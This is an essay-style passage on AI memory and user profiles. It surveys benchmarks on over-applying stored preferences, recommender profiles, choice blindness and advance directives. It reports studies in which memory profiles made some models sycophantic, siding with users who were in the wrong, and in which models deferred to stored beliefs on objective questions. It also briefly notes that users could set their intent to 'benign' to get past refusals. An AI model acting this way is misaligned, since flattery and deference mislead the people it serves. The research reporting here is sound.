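Most tests of an assistant's memory check whether the assistant recalls or follows a preference. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) also checks whether it can avoid applying a valid preference when it shouldn't affect the answer. The benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations built around 45 preferences. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and user request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. For example, one user insists on single-origin coffee brewed by hand and asks what to buy at a market stall. In one situation the user's wristband has plenty of credit, and in the other it has only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn.

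Each of the eight models received the preference among 15 other memories, with an instruction to use memories when relevant. It either chose from four prepared replies or wrote its own. When choosing, the models were right in both situations for 24% to 66% of pairs. When writing, they were right in both for only 4% to 18% of pairs, and they used the preference in both for 71% to 92%. When credit was short, Claude Opus 5 chose the urn's coffee from the prepared replies, but in its own answer to the same question it advised the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

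Recognizing the right answer did little to help the models write it. Even for pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it still used the preference in both of its own answers at least 72% of the time.

Lu and colleagues also removed the memories from six of the models, which comes close to measuring an edit effect. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 for its use of the preference. Removing the memories lowered the average score by 67 to 72 points where the preference applied, and by 56 to 68 points where it didn't. A tester who tried only situations where the preference applied would have concluded that these models handle preferences well.

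The scoring is strict, counting even implicit reliance on the preference as using it, and another language model did the judging. The researchers also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as one drink if the user is alone and another in company, although a user might find such an answer helpful. Still, the models' tendency to apply the preference anyway is too strong for these choices to fully explain.

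A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true but not apply, helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra's share of pairs with both answers right rose from 18% to 27%. Searching the memory by topic wouldn't help, because a coffee preference is on topic whenever someone asks about coffee. *OP-Bench* (2026) points to a possible cause in attention, the mechanism that lets a model's layers draw on earlier text. In its tests, models gave more attention per token to retrieved memories than to the user's question.

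Some memories harm answers they should not influence. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two such failures. In one, a memory from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another part, and the median failure rate was 53%. In the other, the model defers to a belief stored in its memory when the question calls for an objective answer, and the median failure rate was about 97%.

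The researchers used a search algorithm to find cases that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if even one of three answers was bad, so these figures don't estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use. Their controls are more informative because they show that particular memories caused much of the first failure. When the researchers swapped memories between cases at random, its rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of its previous level.

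Pulipaka and colleagues then gave models only memories whose vectors were similar enough to the question's. As they raised the similarity threshold, the average rate of the first failure fell from 50% to 0%, and the rate of the second fell from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a memory that the question required rose from 20% to 97%, so the strictest filter was little better than having no memory. When a second language model selected the memories instead, the rate of the first failure fell to 31% with a much smaller rise in failures to use required memories, but deference to stored beliefs hardly changed.

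Developers may need to learn from users when personalization is desirable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects people's preferences between answers that use the same memories in different ways, rather than assuming a fixed rule.

### More agreeable with a profile

A profile can change behaviour in ways that none of its entries mention. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 messages each. A language model condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

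Without any information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 36%. Adding a memory profile raised these rates by 45 and 33 percentage points, respectively. GPT 4.1 Mini started at 73% and rose by 16 points. The original conversations had much smaller effects on these three models, between 2 and 12 points. The profile made no significant difference to GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, so having a profile doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic.

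The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. In either case, a test that edits one entry at a time could miss the change. Ines might confirm that her entries about length, tone and subject all work, but her assistant might still take her side in a quarrel because it has a profile of her.

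The researchers also gave the models long, artificial conversations on factual subjects, with no details about any user. Sycophancy still rose in some models, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. A test of unlisted influence therefore needs a neutral conversation as long as the anxious one. If the tester compared Ines's apologies with an empty chat, they might wrongly attribute to her apparent anxiety some of the effect of the added text.

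### A written profile as the only channel

Developers can also build a system in which a readable profile is the model's only source of information about a person's past. The clearest examples come from recommender systems, which predict what people will like. These systems usually represent each user as a vector learned from past ratings, and the user can't read or edit that vector. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed replacing it with text short and clear enough for the user to review and correct.

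*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for films and hotels. The software picked out five features from each person's reviews that the person mentioned often and felt strongly about, such as a hotel's pool. A language model then turned a sample of the reviews into a profile of at most 200 tokens. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict the person's rating of an item from the profile and the item's title. GPT-2 did not receive the person's identity or past ratings.

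If $P$ is the profile and $i$ the item, the predicted rating is $\hat{y} = f(P, i)$. A person's history can therefore affect predictions only through the profile, so two people with the same profile get the same predictions, however different their histories. We can know this without understanding the model's activations.

This constraint made the predictions only slightly less accurate. For films, the typical error was 0.94 stars on a five-star scale, compared with 0.925 for a standard method that learns from all the ratings. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, rebuilt the system and got an error of 0.952. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most other studies have also found that recommenders with written profiles are about as accurate as existing systems.

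Ramos and colleagues tested whether users could steer the system by editing their profiles. They took the profiles of 200 users who had expressed no preference about a feature and used a language model to add a liking for it. The system then ranked 200 items, half of which had the feature. For every feature tested, the edit put more items with that feature in the top ten. Dislikes were harder to add because most ratings in the data were high, so the system had few negative profiles to learn from.

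Mamie and van den Bergh ran a different editing test and got much less encouraging results. They replaced a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies with one of someone whose favourite genre is crime and mystery thrillers. Under both profiles, the system predicted ratings for 110 films from each of three genres: crime, action and romance. The predicted ratings rose by an average of 0.07 stars after the change, but by similar amounts in all three genres. Crime films made up 28% of the top 50 before the change and 30% after it.

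The explanation lies in how the prediction divides into parts:

$$\hat{y}(P, i) = \mu + a(P) + b(i) + g(P, i).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $a(P)$ is how generously the profile suggests the user rates, $b(i)$ is how well people like the item in general, and $g(P, i)$ is how well the item suits this profile. For one user, $a(P)$ adds the same amount to every item, so it can't change their order. Only $g$ can rank crime films above romances for a crime fan and below them for someone else. In the rebuilt system, $g$ accounted for 4% of the variation in predictions when the model had only titles, and 16% when it also had descriptions. The generosity term, $a(P)$, accounted for nearly half.

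The system's accuracy scores were good despite this weakness because they covered only items the person had chosen to review. A model can predict those ratings fairly well from how generously the person rates and how well liked the item is generally. In a harder test, Mamie and van den Bergh had recommenders rank one item the user had liked against 99 the user had never reviewed. On average, the profile system placed the liked item at the 54th percentile with titles and the 51st with descriptions, compared with the 50th for chance. Recommending the most popular items to everyone placed it at the 70th, and a standard recommender trained to rank items placed it at the 81st.

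Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training. The model learned to predict ratings of items people had already chosen, so it had no examples of films a person would never pick. If they are right, a model trained to rank items might respond properly to the same written profiles, but they have not tested this. Their results also don't refute the earlier editing experiment, which used many more profiles and chose items differently.

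In the reproduction, the effect of editing the profile depends on which behaviour the tester measures. The new profile clearly changed the predicted ratings but barely changed the order of the films, which is what a user would notice. Similarly, a tester could find that Ines's entry made the assistant use many more harsh words, while the assistant still left the failed argument until the last paragraph.

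### How information gets around the text

A chat assistant can't be restricted to a user's profile as neatly as a recommender can. If the profile is the only text kept from earlier conversations, those conversations can affect the model's answer only through the profile. But the model also needs the current conversation to answer Ines, and the apologetic tone of her messages there still influences the answer separately from the profile.

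A product could use two copies of the model, one to talk to Ines and one to write the criticism from only her draft and profile. Her apologies then couldn't soften the criticism, provided that the first copy passed it on unchanged. But cues in the draft, such as timid phrasing, still could, and the second copy wouldn't be told that the essay is due in ten minutes. The coffee example shows that the situation can matter as much as the preference, so withholding the conversation from the second copy also removes reasons to set a profile entry aside.

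A model can also use a profile for more than its plain meaning. In the rebuilt recommender, the profiles described people's tastes, but the model used them mostly to estimate how generously each person rated films. The line "I like romantic comedies with authentic love stories" led it to predict slightly lower ratings, for films of every genre, than a taste for crime thrillers did, and someone reading the profile would not know this from the text. Mamie and van den Bergh also found that the profiles formed groups in the model's activations, but these groups followed the profiles' wording and matched the genres people had reviewed no better than chance.

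The risk grows if developers train the model that writes the profile together with the model that uses it. Training could then produce wording that improves the predictions but means something different to a human reader, much as a witness and a sketch artist might come to use "sailor" to mean a scar. Ramos and colleagues did not train their profile writer this way, so its training did not reward developing a code. Even so, ordinary wording can reveal a person's education or mood without stating either.

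A tester can check for this by rewording the profile without changing its meaning and measuring the behaviour again. If "I want blunt criticism of my drafts" and "Please criticize my drafts bluntly" lead to clearly different comments, Ines couldn't find the cause by reading either version. It might be an inference about her or an arbitrary sensitivity to phrasing. More rewordings, or a read-out, could help show which it is.

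### Editing the model's representation of a person

The reverse approach lets the model form its own representation of the user, but allows the user to inspect and change it. The TalkTuner dashboard did this for four demographic attributes. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) survey eleven interfaces to the insides of neural networks. They class only three as suitable for ordinary users. TalkTuner is the only one of the eleven that deals with what a model represents about its user.

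A proposed successor, *Latent Mirror*, is much more ambitious, but nobody has built it. In the proposal's example, a user wonders why the assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and shorter walks. Latent Mirror would search the user's past conversations and the model's activations for a cause. It would report that the model may have inferred a chronic health condition, and show the passage where the user once mentioned a symptom. The user could then suppress the inference and compare the new suggestions with the old ones.

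This would be much more useful to Ines than a list of stored facts, because she would learn that the model represents her as easily discouraged and which of her messages caused this. If she then suppressed the inference and asked for feedback again, she would herself be running a small test of unlisted influence.

Making her correction last is harder. The activations disappear after the conversation, so the product would have to store an instruction to suppress "easily discouraged" and apply it in each new conversation. That instruction is also a lasting record about Ines. The product could store it as a sentence, which would make it a line in a stored profile, or as a direction in the model's activations, which might not work after a change of model, since the user vectors that Holmov and colleagues moved between models only partly kept their meaning.

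The display of a model's inferences about a user could also be incomplete or wrong. TalkTuner could show only attributes for which it had probes, and Ines might assume the list was complete. Decoders that produce ordinary language can describe more attributes, but Huang and colleagues warn that these descriptions can have no basis in the model's computation. A user who suppressed an inference that the model had never made might see no change, or might mistake an unrelated change for success.

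Editing one attribute can also affect others. In Holmov and colleagues' tests on one model, such edits altered more than a third of the answers about other attributes. If Ines turned down "easily discouraged", the model might also start to treat her as more experienced than she is and stop explaining technical terms. The dashboard might not show this change, so she would have to notice it in the answers. If she edited a profile entry instead, she could at least read the sentence she was changing, although the side effects can be just as hard to predict.

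Huang and colleagues also point out that others could use this information for their own purposes. A company that can read a detailed model of someone's habits and worries can tailor messages or advertisements to them. The information could be sensitive, as in the health example, where a guess that existed only briefly in the model's activations becomes a readable statement about a possible illness. Huang and colleagues argue that people should have the same rights to access, correct, erase and move this data as they have with other personal data.

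Users could also misuse the controls. Because a model's assumptions about a user's intent affect what it refuses, someone who wanted help with a crime could set their own intentions to "benign". A company would probably have to lock or hide that control, so even an honest company might not let users edit everything that affects their answers.

### When the profile and a read-out disagree

A page might show Ines's profile next to a read-out of the model's activations. The profile contains her line about blunt criticism, and the read-out labels her "easily discouraged". Both can be true, because the first is about what she asked for and the second is about how she might react, and plenty of people want criticism that they find hard to take. The two would conflict if the profile described her as an experienced writer and the read-out labelled her a beginner.

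Even a real conflict doesn't by itself show whether Ines's entry is out of date, the model has misjudged her, or the read-out is wrong about the model. Someone could check the entry by asking her, but researchers would have to check the read-out by comparing it with how the model treats her.

A disagreement also does not show that the model's answers have suffered. Mamie and van den Bergh pushed their recommender's activations from romance towards crime until a probe's estimate of the probability that the user was a crime fan rose from 6% to 100%. The average rating of crime films fell slightly, and their average rank moved by no more than 0.2 places out of 330. Some of the probe's response was expected, because the researchers had built the push from the same difference that the probe measures. But a page displaying the probe's estimate would have shown a complete change of taste when the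 recommendations had barely changed.

A disagreement still helps testers choose what to test, since they can't vary every feature of a conversation. A read-out of "easily discouraged", for example, suggests trying Ines's messages with and without the apologies. If the share of blunt answers hardly changes, the label matters little for her feedback. If the apologies lower that share by 25 points, as in the invented example, the product could tell her that her tone is softening the criticism and ask whether she wants that. Her answer could then go into the profile, where she can find it later.

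Agreement between a user's stored profile and a read-out of the model's activations can be weaker evidence than it seems. When the profile is in the prompt, its text affects the activations, so a read-out of "wants blunt criticism" may only repeat the profile entry. To check, a tester can remove the profile, run the same conversation and take the read-out again. If it still indicates that the user wants bluntness, the model has inferred this from the user's messages. But if the assistant wrote the profile entry from similar earlier messages, the entry and the read-out would agree because they rest on the same kind of evidence, and both could be wrong for the same reason.

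## How well a profile describes a person, and whether the person's corrections improve it

A profile entry and a read-out can agree about Ines and both be wrong, so checking the profile requires comparing it with Ines herself. Researchers usually do this by writing a profile from some of a person's judgements or choices, hiding the rest, and testing how well a model with the profile predicts the hidden ones. A good score shows that the profile contains information about the person, but not that the person holds the values it lists.

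### Profiles written from past judgements

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) studies ratings on which people disagree, such as whether a comment counts as hate speech. One language model, the writer, read some of a person's ratings and wrote a bulleted list of values or beliefs the person might hold. Its prompt allowed speculation as long as the list was exhaustive. Another model, the predictor, then guessed the person's remaining ratings from the list. The researchers trained only the predictor, so training could not turn the profiles into a code that only the models could interpret. They tested the predictor on people whose ratings had not been used to train it.

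To measure how much the profile added, they also trained three other kinds of predictor. One received no information about the person, another received the person's demographics, and the third received up to 32 of the past ratings themselves. The table gives the percentage of hidden ratings that each predictor got right on the four larger collections.

| Collection | No information | Demographics | Value profile | Past ratings |
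|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (US opinion survey) | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 62.3 |
| Hate speech | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| DICES (toxicity) | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | 59.2 | none | 77.3 | 77.9 |

The results for ValuePrism look best but are the least informative about people, because each of its "raters" is a single value, right or duty, together with the judgements that follow from it. Inferring one value from such judgements is easier than describing someone who has dozens of values and applies them unevenly.

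For hate speech and toxicity, demographics barely improved predictions, and value profiles did clearly better. On OpinionQA, demographics did slightly better than value profiles. They included political ideology, which alone predicted 59.2% of the answers. A predictor given both demographics and the profile predicted 62.4%, about the same as one given the raw ratings.

Sorensen and colleagues report that the profiles preserved over 70% of the usable information in the ratings. They define usable information as

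$$I = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, g),$$

where $X$ is the question, $Y$ is the person's answer, and $g$ is whatever the predictor receives about the person. $H$ is the predictor's average surprise, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real answer. On OpinionQA, $H$ was 0.987 with no information, 0.870 with the profile and 0.829 with the ratings. The profile therefore provided 0.117 of a possible 0.158, or 74%.

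The profile kept 74% of the predictive information in the ratings, but the ratings themselves improved predictions only by a fairly small amount. Converted back into probabilities, the typical chance the predictor gave a person's real answer rose from 37% to 42% with the profile, and to 44% with the ratings. So "over 70%" describes how well the writer summarized the ratings it read. Even a profile that kept all of that information could leave most of a person's answers hard to predict.

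The quality of the profile also depends heavily on which model writes it. These figures are for profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model. Profiles written by the much smaller Gemma 2 9B preserved 43% of the information on OpinionQA and 18% on hate speech, and on toxicity they made the predictions worse than using no profile. A user reading a fluent profile of their values can't easily tell how well it describes them.

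Another result suggests that a profile can score well without describing the person well. Sorensen and colleagues selected eight profiles from a pool of 100 and assigned each person the one that best fitted some of their ratings. On OpinionQA, these stock profiles preserved 77% of the information, compared with 74% for a profile written for each person. On toxicity, they preserved 93%, compared with 71%. On these two datasets, therefore, most people were as easy to predict from a description of somebody else as from their own. On hate speech, however, the stock profiles preserved only 46%, compared with 76% for individual ones.

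The predictor did at least use the profiles sensibly. Asked whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, it gave "moral" a probability of 92% under a profile that stressed individual liberty and "immoral" a probability of 94% under one that stressed the collective good. The researchers also showed Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. It was correct 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the collection, but the researchers had picked pairs of profiles whose predictions differed most.

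But several sets of values can fit the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the writer may choose among them arbitrarily. Someone who rates a rude comment as harmless may care about free speech, may think that adults should shrug off insults, or may have been clicking quickly. These three people would rate the next rude comment the same way but want quite different help with a letter of complaint about a neighbour, which is another instance of the pointers problem. The researchers say that future work could ask people how well the profiles represent them.

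### Predicting choices, ratings and values

An assistant that shops for someone has to predict choices as well as ratings, and a profile can predict one well and the other poorly. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, though that was not its purpose. Its system, BLUE, is meant to combine the readability of a written profile with the accuracy of the learned vectors that recommenders normally use.

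A small language model writes a profile from a user's past purchases or reviews, and a separate model turns the text into a vector $e$. Training rewards the writer when $e$ is closer to the vector $h_+$ of the item the user chose next than to the vectors $h_j$ of other items:

$$R = \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(e, h_+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(e, h_+)/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(e, h_j)/\tau)}.$$

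Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the reward depends on it. The full reward includes a matching term that compares different users for the same item, and a bonus if the writer can use the profile to pick the next item from a multiple-choice list.

Tan and colleagues trained the profile-writing model on clothing purchases and then tested it on other goods. For books, their recommender ranked the one a user chose next against 99 random ones. It placed the right book in the top ten for 47% of users with the profile alone, compared with 26% with the user's whole history. A good summary can therefore be more useful to a recommender than the full record, much of which is noise.

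They also gave the profiles to a larger language model and asked it to predict both the next item and the user's rating. On Google reviews of local businesses, it picked the right business 35% of the time with the profile and 22% with the full history. But its predicted ratings were off by an average of 1.82 stars with the profile and 0.84 with the history. Rating predictions were worse with the profile on all five collections, by 0.45 to 0.99 stars. The training probably explains this, because it rewarded profiles for predicting the user's next choice and never for predicting the rating. People often choose places they wouldn't rate highly, such as a mediocre café next to the office.

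Adding the ten most recent reviews to the profile brought the figures for Google reviews to 51% and 1.11 stars. When Tan and colleagues removed the multiple-choice bonus from the training, the recommender worked as well as before, but the average error in the predicted ratings rose to 1.44 stars. So a change in a profile's wording can improve a recommender's vectors without making the profile more informative to a reader.

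The worked example in the BLUE paper also shows how little this kind of training has to do with values. In its discussion, the paper criticizes rival profiles of one shopper for overemphasizing children's clothing and praises BLUE for identifying a core preference for practical workwear. In the caption to the same example, it credits BLUE with picking up the children's clothing and so predicting that the next purchase would be for a baby. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but in either case the next purchase determined which profile earned the reward. A gift for a colleague's baby would have counted as much as a purchase for the shopper's own baby.

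Social media posts might reveal more about what people care about than their purchases do. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) had a language model read up to 100 posts by each of 826 users of Bluesky, a social network. The model extracted attributes and preferences from the posts, removed duplicates and contradictions, and condensed the rest into a short biography of each user.

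A large model used these biographies to simulate how each of the 826 people would respond to films, books, news stories and questions, and the researchers trained smaller models on its answers. They then tested the smaller models on other people's likes, not on what the same 826 people did next. Models trained with the real profiles beat models trained with invented ones in 13 of 15 comparisons across films, books and news. The training made the models worse on music and brought no gain on the PRISM conversations.

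This is evidence that real posts produce a more varied and lifelike group of people than a model invents. The invented people came from a narrow range of countries and backgrounds. The evidence doesn't show that any one biography describes a person fairly, and two features of the method could distort a biography. The method ignores when people wrote their posts, so it can combine a view from last year with its opposite from this year. It also removes contradictions, although people's values often conflict. For example, Ines wants blunt criticism and finds it hard to take, but the method might keep only one of those facts.

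Sorensen and colleagues predicted ratings, BLUE predicts the next choice, and the Bluesky profiles improved predictions of what strangers like. None of these projects predicted values. The word appears when a model explains the ratings, and nobody asked the raters whether the explanation was right.

### Four reasons for the same edit

Letting people correct their profiles seems the obvious way to fix errors in them. Suppose the assistant writes "Easily discouraged by criticism" in Ines's profile, and she deletes it. She could have any of four reasons for doing so.

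The line may be false. Perhaps she apologizes for her drafts because she was brought up to be modest, and harsh reviews don't bother her. In that case, deleting the line makes the profile a more accurate record of who she is now.

She may have changed her mind or outgrown the description. If so, the line was accurate when the assistant wrote it, and deleting it makes the profile more current, provided the change is real. But people also announce changes that don't last. Someone who feels fearless after a good review may feel differently a few days later. A dated history would help, because an entry that was once true is still evidence about the person, unlike one that was always false.

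Or the line may be true, and Ines may dislike it. She wants to become someone who can hear that an argument fails and get on with fixing it. If she deletes the line or replaces it with "I take criticism well", the profile describes the person she wishes to be. It is then less accurate about Ines as she is now, and a model that relies on it will predict her reactions less well. But it may be a better guide to what she would want on reflection.

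Finally, she may have deleted the entry because she knows that she is easily discouraged but doesn't want a company to have that on file, or her sister to see it on a shared laptop. The deletion then makes the profile less complete. It doesn't mean that she wants rougher treatment, and she might be pleased if the assistant went on being tactful.

The software receives the same edit whatever her reason, but her reason changes what she would want from the assistant afterwards. If the line was false, the assistant should drop the assumption. If she is trying to change, it should be blunt and perhaps remember that bluntness will be hard for her. If she wants privacy, it should delete the text but could remain tactful. A product could ask for her reason, but if the menu offered "wrong", "out of date", "something I'm working on" and "private", choosing "private" would confirm that the line is true.

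There seems to be no published study of whether people's edits make their profiles more accurate. The recommender experiments tested whether systems respond to an edit, which is a different question. Sorensen and colleagues' measure would suit such a study. Researchers could let people edit their value profiles and record their reasons, then compare how well the old and new versions predict ratings the people give later:

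$$\Delta = H(Y \mid X, g_{\text{before}}) - H(Y \mid X, g_{\text{after}}).$$

A positive $\Delta$ would mean that the edits had made the profile more informative. Correcting errors should raise $\Delta$. Hiding information should lower it, and describing the person one wishes to be should usually lower it too, at least until the person changes.

A company should therefore be careful about using a score like this to decide which edits to trust. One of the stock profiles for toxicity ratings includes the line "Lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity". Few people would leave that in a description of their values, and they might be right to remove it, because it is a criticism of them rather than something they believe. But if the line helps predict their ratings, deleting it will lower the score. A system trained to maximize the score would learn to discount edits that people make to reject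 their own habits.

### Whether people notice a wrong entry

Ines can correct an error only if she notices it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested how well people recognize their own moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

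A conjuring trick with the clipboard reversed some of the statements after participants had rated them. These statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that the state should forbid mass surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed that the state should permit it.

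Participants then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which the researchers had reversed. After each explanation, the experimenter summed up the participant's view ("so you do agree that...") to prevent misunderstanding. Participants immediately spotted 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues. These figures rise to 44% and 50% when they include participants who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Participants therefore missed at least half of the reversals, and 69% of them accepted at least one.

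Many participants went further and defended the reversed opinion. Three judges read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Some of the opinions reversed without the person noticing were strong ones. The average unnoticed reversal moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People noticed more often when they had given extreme answers, but even when the original answer was a 1 or a 9, 31% of reversals went unnoticed. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. Politically active participants noticed more reversals of current issues than of general principles, so familiarity with the particular question seems to help more than general conviction.

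Psychologists call the effect *choice blindness*, and it also occurs outside moral judgments. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) describes the first experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the other photograph. They missed 87% of the switches as they happened. The paper's own study found that greater personal relevance did not change the effect in young people. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note that researchers have replicated the effect in various domains, and that people can come to like the switched option more within seconds.

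*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) reports signs of "unconscious detection", which would mean that people can register a switch without realizing it. Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that people have no real moral attitudes. Some participants may have accepted a reversal because they could see both sides of a hard question, which the researchers describe as openness to change.

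The result makes a person's approval of a stored profile weaker evidence that the profile is accurate. If Ines reviewed 100 entries, ten of them wrong, and removed half of the errors because she caught only that share, as participants did with their own opinions, five of the remaining 95 entries would still be wrong. Those five would now appear to have her approval, and if she had explained to herself why they were true, she might have started to believe them.

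A profile page differs from the clipboard in ways that could help or hurt Ines's judgment. She can take her time, nobody is standing in front of her, and she may know that a model wrote the entries, which gives her a reason for suspicion that the people in the park didn't have. But they had given their answers minutes earlier, while Ines may be reading about something she said last spring. Many entries are also vaguer than the survey statements, and a vague entry such as "values honesty" is easy to accept whatever it was supposed to mean.

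### What a written statement does for its reader

Medicine has long used *advance directives*, in which people record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. A *surrogate*, often a spouse or child, may then have to choose as the patient would have chosen. The surrogate is in roughly the same position as an assistant with a profile, since both have to apply general statements to a situation the writer may not have foreseen.

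In *Advance directives as acts of communication*, Ditto and colleagues (2001) ran a randomized trial to test the assumption behind advance directives, which is that they help surrogates understand what patients want. A summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, apparently describes the plan for the same project. The plan was to compare three ways of collecting directives, in a study of 400 older outpatients and the surrogates they had chosen.

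The trial did not support the assumption. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* (2012), a review of such experiments, lists the trial among the failures. In another trial in the review, 30 older women discussed their values with their surrogates, who then tried to make 30 hypothetical medical decisions as the women would. For 27 of the decisions, these surrogates agreed with the women no more often than surrogates who had not had the discussion, allowing for chance.

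Surrogates in general are only moderately accurate. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes an analysis of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said what they would want in hypothetical cases, and the surrogates predicted their answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin the law would have appointed, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy.

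Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the cases where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These cases were probably easier than average, since the surrogates did better on them than overall. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) had reported a similar result in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*. The most common preferences predicted the choices of 401 outpatients aged 65 or over as well as the patients' own surrogates did.

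This resembles the OpinionQA result, where demographics predicted answers about as well as individual profiles did. When most people in a group want the same thing, it is hard to improve on the group average. Individual pointers matter most for people who differ from that average, and a method can serve these people badly and still score well overall.

The reason directives did so little for surrogates is less clear. A patient may write something too general to settle the case, or may misunderstand what a treatment involves. Or the surrogate may read the directive correctly but trust their own impression of the patient more, much as a model's inference about Ines can outweigh her profile. Language models have at least one advantage, which is that they choose the right setting almost every time when a stored preference matches the situation exactly. But they often apply a preference where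 it doesn't belong, which is also a failure to work out what a general statement means in a particular case.

The comparison has limits. The studies counted a surrogate as right for matching what a healthy or mildly ill person said they would want in an imagined future, and that person may have been wrong. Also, Ines is awake and can read the assistant's comments and object to them, so her profile doesn't have to be completely right in advance.

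### What a person's endorsement is worth

The medical results led Shalowitz and colleagues to ask whether it matters more which decision gets made or who makes it. If a statistical rule predicted a patient's wishes better than her daughter could, the patient might still want her daughter to decide. Similarly, even if the model's inferences predict Ines's reactions better than the profile entries she has approved, it doesn't follow that the assistant should ignore those entries.

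Some profile entries describe a person, while others are more like instructions for how to treat them. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. If a shopper's basket doesn't match the receipt, the receipt is wrong, but if it doesn't match the shopping list, the mistake is in the basket. Entries such as "allergic to penicillin" or "has published two essays" work like receipts. When Ines writes "Treat me as someone who can take criticism", the entry works more like a list. Evidence that she takes criticism badly doesn't refute it, because she was giving an instruction.

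This suggests an argument that a profile can have authority even where it is inaccurate. How other people treat Ines, and which of her conflicting wishes they help her with, is partly her decision, and she makes it when she endorses an entry. An assistant that overrides the entry because it can predict her behaviour better is replacing her decision with its prediction. Similarly, doctors accept that a competent patient can refuse an operation, even when they are sure she will regret it.

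Sorensen and colleagues give a related reason for representing people by values rather than demographics. People can to some extent choose their values but not their country of birth, so it may be fairer to represent them by values they endorse. They also compare editing a value profile to *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A person starts from particular judgements, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever seems less convincing on reflection. In a value profile, the ratings are the judgements and the model proposes the principles. The user can then reject a principle they wouldn't defend, even if it fits the ratings perfectly.

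A person's endorsement can't change plain matters of fact. If Ines deletes a true entry saying penicillin is dangerous to her, it is still dangerous. She also can't authorize an assistant to wrong someone else. The argument covers how she wants to be treated and what she wants help with, which are the main purposes of a pointer to her values.

But people know themselves poorly. In the park study, more than half of the participants argued for moral positions they had rejected a few minutes earlier. Ellis and Huang's subjects could not tell which of two agents represented them better. If Ines would endorse whatever is in her profile, her endorsement adds nothing to it, and the real authority lies with the model that wrote it or the company that trained the model.

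A defender of endorsement can answer that decisions don't require much self-knowledge. People get married, take jobs and make promises based on mistaken ideas about themselves, and we still consider the decisions theirs. But a decision does require that the person knew what they were agreeing to. The participants in the park didn't, because the researchers had changed the words after getting their answers. Choice blindness is therefore a serious problem for entries that a model wrote and a user approved at a glance, and a smaller one for sentences the user wrote, though people can forget or misread their own sentences too.

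So endorsement comes in degrees. Failing to delete an entry hardly counts, since most users may never have opened the page. Clicking "approve" counts a little, writing the entry counts more, and keeping it after seeing what it does counts more still. A product could show Ines two sets of comments on one of her old drafts, one written with the line about bluntness and one without, and ask her to choose. It could also show her an entry next to its opposite, without revealing which one it has stored. That would test whether she recognizes her own view, without the deception used with the clipboard.

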